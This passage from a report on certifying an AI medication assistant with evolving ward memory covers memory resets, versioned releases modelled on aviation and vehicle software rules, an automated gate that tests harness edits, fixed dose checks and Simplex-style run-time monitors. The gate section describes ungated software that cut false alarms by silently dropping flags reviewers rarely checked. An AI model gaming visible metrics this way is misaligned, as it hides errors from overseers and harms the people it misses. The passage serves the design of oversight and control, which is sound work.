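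That claim depends on how fast harmful notes form. If 8% of sound memories gained a harmful note each week, the failure rate would pass 1% in the second week, and a monthly reset would come too late. A reset also deletes useful notes, so a nurse might have to correct the same mistake every month. Resetting to a short list of reviewed notes instead of an empty memory would avoid some of these repeated corrections.

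### Released versions in aviation and road vehicles

With versioned memory, the provider freezes the ward notes, releases reviewed additions, and keeps each old version in case something goes wrong.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, takes a similar approach to machine learning. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers models that stay "frozen" after approval and excludes those that learn in operation. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It told the trade publisher Halldale that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted" in certified environments at this stage (*Navigating the Runway*). Manufacturers would train models offline, release updates through a documented change process and monitor performance in service.

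EASA may relax this position later. In June, EASA (2026) opened a new draft of the concept paper for comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and operations with no human present. However, developers can do reinforcement learning before approval, so including it does not mean accepting aircraft that learn in flight.

The assistant's notes change every day, but its model is frozen, so it would arguably satisfy a ban on learning in operation. A regulator could close this gap by treating the notes as part of the configuration. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists configuration control among the evidence it expects for AI systems.

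Road vehicles have a more developed system for identifying versions. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets rules for software updates and for how manufacturers manage them. An identifier called the RXSWIN identifies the software relevant to a vehicle's approval under a particular UN regulation, such as the one on steering. According to itemis, a company that sells engineering software, the manufacturer must be able to show which software versions each identifier covers. It must also assess whether each update affects the existing approval.

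Unlike a digital fingerprint, such an identifier doesn't have to change when someone corrects a typo, but someone has to decide which software is relevant. For the assistant, that again means deciding whether the ward notes count as relevant software.

Vehicle regulators are still working out how approvals should keep up with software updates. According to an action plan from February 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA*, authorities need to show that a vehicle complied at a specific time, not only when it went on sale. The plan proposes numbering approval extensions in a way that takes account of software updates. Dated snapshots of the ward memories would serve the same purpose for the assistant.

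Vehicles also provide a precedent for rollback, since Regulation 156 requires them to be able to recover from a failed over-the-air update (Intecs Solutions, *R156*, 2021). Rolling back the assistant's memory is technically easy, but the old notes may no longer match how the hospital works. If the laboratory has changed its creatinine units since March, restoring the March notes could bring back an instruction that assumes the old units. The provider should therefore retest an old version before restoring it, unless the current version is so dangerous that the assistant has to stop immediately.

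### A gate that tests every change

Versioned memory relies on people to prepare each release. An automatic gate can handle more changes because software tests each one and admits it only if it meets set conditions. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, October 2026) proposes such a gate for AI agents that help decide on loans and evaluates it in a simulation.

In this design, the model's weights stay fixed and the agent may change only its harness, which consists of its instructions, its rules for using tools and the checks it runs. Akhtyamov argues that a supervisor can review a change to the harness because it is a readable edit with a cause and a test result, whereas a change to the weights is neither readable nor easy to divide into separate decisions.

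The simulation is of a screen that checks the people behind a borrower. Each alert contains a match with an official list, a damaging news report or a politically exposed person, and the chain of companies through which the person owns a stake. The screen flags or clears each case. At first, it should flag anyone with a relevant match and a stake of at least 25% through the first company in the chain.

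After 70% of the 23,000 alerts, the supervisor reinterprets the rule. Depending on the run, the new rule raises the ownership threshold, drops some kinds of match, or counts the effective stake along the whole chain. Under the last of these, someone who owns 60% of a company that owns 40% of the borrower has a stake of only 24%. In every case, the old screen now flags too many people, and the software has to repair it:

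1. After every 500 alerts, the software groups the errors that analysts have found. Analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones.
2. For each of the three most common groups of errors, the software proposes up to three small edits, such as a higher ownership threshold.
3. If a group of errors goes three rounds without a successful edit, the software tries replacing the whole check with another from a fixed library.
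4. The gate tests every proposal on about 8,000 stored cases and records the result in a tamper-evident log before any change takes effect.

The gate has two conditions. Suppose a proposal aims to reduce false alarms. Among the $n$ stored cases that the screen should clear, it corrects $b$ errors and introduces $c$ new ones. Its measured improvement and the variance of that estimate are

$$\hat g=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{var}}=\frac{b+c}{n^2}-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n^3}$$

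The gate admits the proposal only if

$$\hat g-1.96\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{var}}}>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{r}{m}\le 0.005$$

Here $m$ is the number of stored cases of any kind that the current screen gets right, and $r$ is the number of those that the proposal would get wrong. A change must therefore bring a statistically significant improvement and make at most 0.5% of the currently correct decisions wrong.

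In one run, the software first proposed ignoring matches with official lists. Among 4,561 cases, this removed 287 false alarms and added four, a net improvement of 6.2 percentage points, so it met the first condition. But it would have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) wrong, and the gate rejected it. After 21 rejected edits, the software turned to the library. Its fifth attempt there replaced the check on the first company with one on the effective stake, which cut false alarms by 26.3 points and made only 21 correct decisions (0.31%) wrong.

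Akhtyamov also ran the same software without the gate, so it accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. The table shows average results for medium-sized changes to the rule. Both versions brought false alarms down to about 2%.

| Change to the rule | False alarms with no repair | Missed flags without the gate | Missed flags with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold | 28.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
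| Fewer kinds of match | 36.9% | 79.7% | 1.8% |
| Effective stake | 27.4% | 32.7% | 1.9% |

Without the gate, the software often reduced false alarms by no longer flagging people it should have flagged. Analysts seldom reviewed cleared cases, so almost nobody saw the misses. The medication assistant could go wrong in the same way. Staff complain when it is too cautious, but they may not notice a dose that is slightly too low.

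Over all 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of those 144 increased errors on a second set of stored cases that the gate had not used. Without the gate, the software admitted 550 changes, and 309 of them increased errors on that set. Akhtyamov acknowledges that finding no harmful changes among the 144 is weak evidence, because both sets came from the same stream and a change that passes on one will almost always pass on the other. The comparison of missed flags is more convincing because it uses later cases.

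### What the gate gets wrong

A gate needs up-to-date answers to test against. When Akhtyamov left the old rule's answers in the stored cases, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly correct. To update the answers, someone had to write the new rule as a program and apply it to the old cases. For the assistant, a pharmacist would have to revise the test answers whenever a guideline changed, or the gate would block changes to the old doses.

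The gate can also reject a good change because it is large. In the hardest version of the effective-stake problem, random errors made the correct repair appear to spoil too many decisions, and the system recovered in only five of ten runs. Raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% let the system recover in all ten runs without admitting a harmful change. This does not show that 1% is safe, because the experiment included few changes that would have tested the difference between the two tolerances.

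The simulation used only synthetic data and no language model. A fixed rule acted as the agent, and a random search proposed edits from a library that already contained the right answer. The experiment therefore supports the acceptance rule but does not show whether the rule works with free text, which can go wrong in many more ways. Akhtyamov also tested only one check and one rule change at a time, and no supervisor has reviewed the design.

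The same rule would be a poor fit for the ward notes because it would remove most personalisation. To count as a significant improvement on 2,000 test tasks, a note would have to correct at least four unsafe answers and cause none. The request from the children's ward for milligrams per kilogram makes answers more convenient but may not correct any unsafe ones, in which case the gate would reject it.

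Random errors could also make a harmless note look harmful. In the simulation, the old and new versions made the same random errors, which language models would not do. If the assistant's 0.5% failure rate were entirely random, a note with no effect would appear to spoil more than 0.5% of the correct answers slightly more than half the time. To reduce this problem, the provider could repeat each test task several times, at several times the cost.

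If the provider dropped the first condition and required only that each note do little harm, small losses could add up. The gate compares each proposal with the current version, so every admitted note could make another 0.5% of correct answers wrong. Two such notes could raise the assistant's failure rate from 0.5% to nearly 1.5%. This is bio-creep again, so the gate would also need to limit the total loss since certification.

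The gate would also need certification. An assessor could submit notes known to be harmful and count how many the gate admits. If it admitted none of about 300 such notes, the assessor could conclude with 95% confidence that it admits fewer than 1% of notes like them. If 1% of the 36,000 notes that staff create in six months were harmful, a gate that missed 1% of those would still admit about four. The assessor would have to choose realistic harmful notes, which is difficult because harmful notes can look harmless, as the rounding note did.

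Akhtyamov argues that a fixed set of permitted edits and a fixed acceptance rule could qualify as pre-determined changes under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act. The argument is plausible for a credit screen with a short list of possible edits, but harder to make for free-text notes. These limits would not remove the need for monitoring, because they do not control the hosted model or outside tools.

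### Limits that hold for every memory

If a property holds in every state a system can reach, a certifier does not need to know the system's current state. A provider can make this practical by allowing very few states. Suppose each ward could choose only among three options for each of four settings, such as units and length of answer. There would be 81 possible memories, and testing each with 2,000 tasks would take 162,000 tests, slightly fewer than the number of real tasks the assistant handles in a year. The wards could keep their preferred units but could not teach the assistant anything beyond these settings.

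A provider can also leave the memory free and put a fixed check between the model and its actions. Let $y_t$ be what the model proposes and $z_t$ the facts about the patient that the check reads for itself. The check, $h$, determines the action $a_t$:

$$a_t=h(y_t,z_t),\qquad h(y,z)\in A(z)\ \text{for every possible } y$$

$A(z)$ is the set of permitted actions for a patient with those facts. The condition holds for every proposal, whatever memory produced it. The certifier can examine $h$, the source of $z_t$ and the connections between them without reading any ward notes.

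Suppose the maximum dose of a painkiller is 4,000 milligrams in 24 hours. A patient has already had 3,000, and the assistant drafts a prescription for another 2,000. The check adds the two and, because the total exceeds the limit, sends the draft to the ward pharmacist. A prescription for 1,000 milligrams would go to the doctor for signature. The result is the same whether the ward memory is empty or contains 1,800 notes, including an instruction to ignore dose limits.

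This guarantee still depends on state outside the fixed layer, including the patient's record. If the emergency department gave a dose and nobody recorded it, the check will permit too much. A limit that depends on kidney function would also be wrong if the laboratory introduced an assay that reads 10% high. However, the facts the fixed layer needs are fewer and easier to audit than the ward notes.

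Every dose must also pass through the check. If the check covers only the prescription tool, the assistant can still tell a nurse in an ordinary reply to give 2,000 milligrams. The provider could require the assistant to put every dose in a separate field that the check reads, and block replies that mention a dose anywhere else. But finding every such mention requires interpreting ordinary language, so this part of the guarantee would be weaker than the part that relies on arithmetic.

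The method works for "never exceed this dose" because a program can check that rule from a few recorded facts, but no program can check "give sound advice" this way. The kidney-ward nurse's note could lead the assistant to recommend too little of a blood thinner, which a maximum dose wouldn't prevent. Adding a minimum dose would help some patients but endanger one who is bleeding and should get none. To cover every case, the developers would have to write down the right dose for each patient, and the hospital would then hardly need the model's advice. UpDoc comes close to this, with a fixed protocol behind a conversational interface.

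A dose limit can therefore support a claim about overdoses without supporting the certified failure rate. If a quarter of the assistant's unsafe answers were doses above the limit, the check would reduce the failure rate from 1.6% to 1.2%, which is still too high.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and they use it for controllers that they cannot fully verify. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update them safely during operation. It has three parts:

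- an advanced controller, which performs well but has no safety guarantee;
- a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified;
- a monitor that switches to the backup before the system leaves its safe range.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one example, Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from crashing into the ground. When a collision is imminent, its backup controller takes over and performs a set manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. The certifier concentrates on the monitor, the switching logic and that manoeuvre, because they have to work whatever the normal controller does.

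The approach is particularly useful for adaptive flight control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings in flight, for instance after wing damage. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that run-time assurance becomes more important as controllers become more adaptive and use machine learning. The paper extends the method to systems with several components. Each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others meet stated conditions, and together these guarantees protect the whole system.

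Some researchers now apply the same idea to AI agents. In *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operations, learned agents propose actions, validated programs provide the trusted alternative, and a rules engine decides between them. Such a layer permits the learned component to act only while the conditions for safe operation hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the layer does not verify the component itself.

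The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers can measure an aircraft's height and speed and calculate when it will hit the ground, but they have no equivalent equation for when a course of medical advice will harm a patient. A hospital also lacks a backup that is always safe. Sending a blocked prescription to the pharmacist prevents an overdose, but a patient who urgently needs the drug may have to wait for it, especially at night.

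Good backups are hard to build even for machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design that does not need to trust the backup controller in advance. Its monitor checks each proposed sequence of commands and keeps the last safe sequence in reserve. In a simulation, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and always stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The method works when a program can calculate what a sequence of commands will do, which is possible for the aircraft but not for most medical advice.

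The monitor can also limit how well a good controller performs. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. They derive conditions under which a monitor may use the machine-learning component's outputs, which most such designs prohibit, without losing its safety guarantee. The medication assistant's dose check involves a similar trade-off. One limit for all adults would be too high for some frail patients, and lowering it would block doses that others need. Separate limits for different patients would be more accurate, but the check would then depend on more facts, each of which could be wrong.
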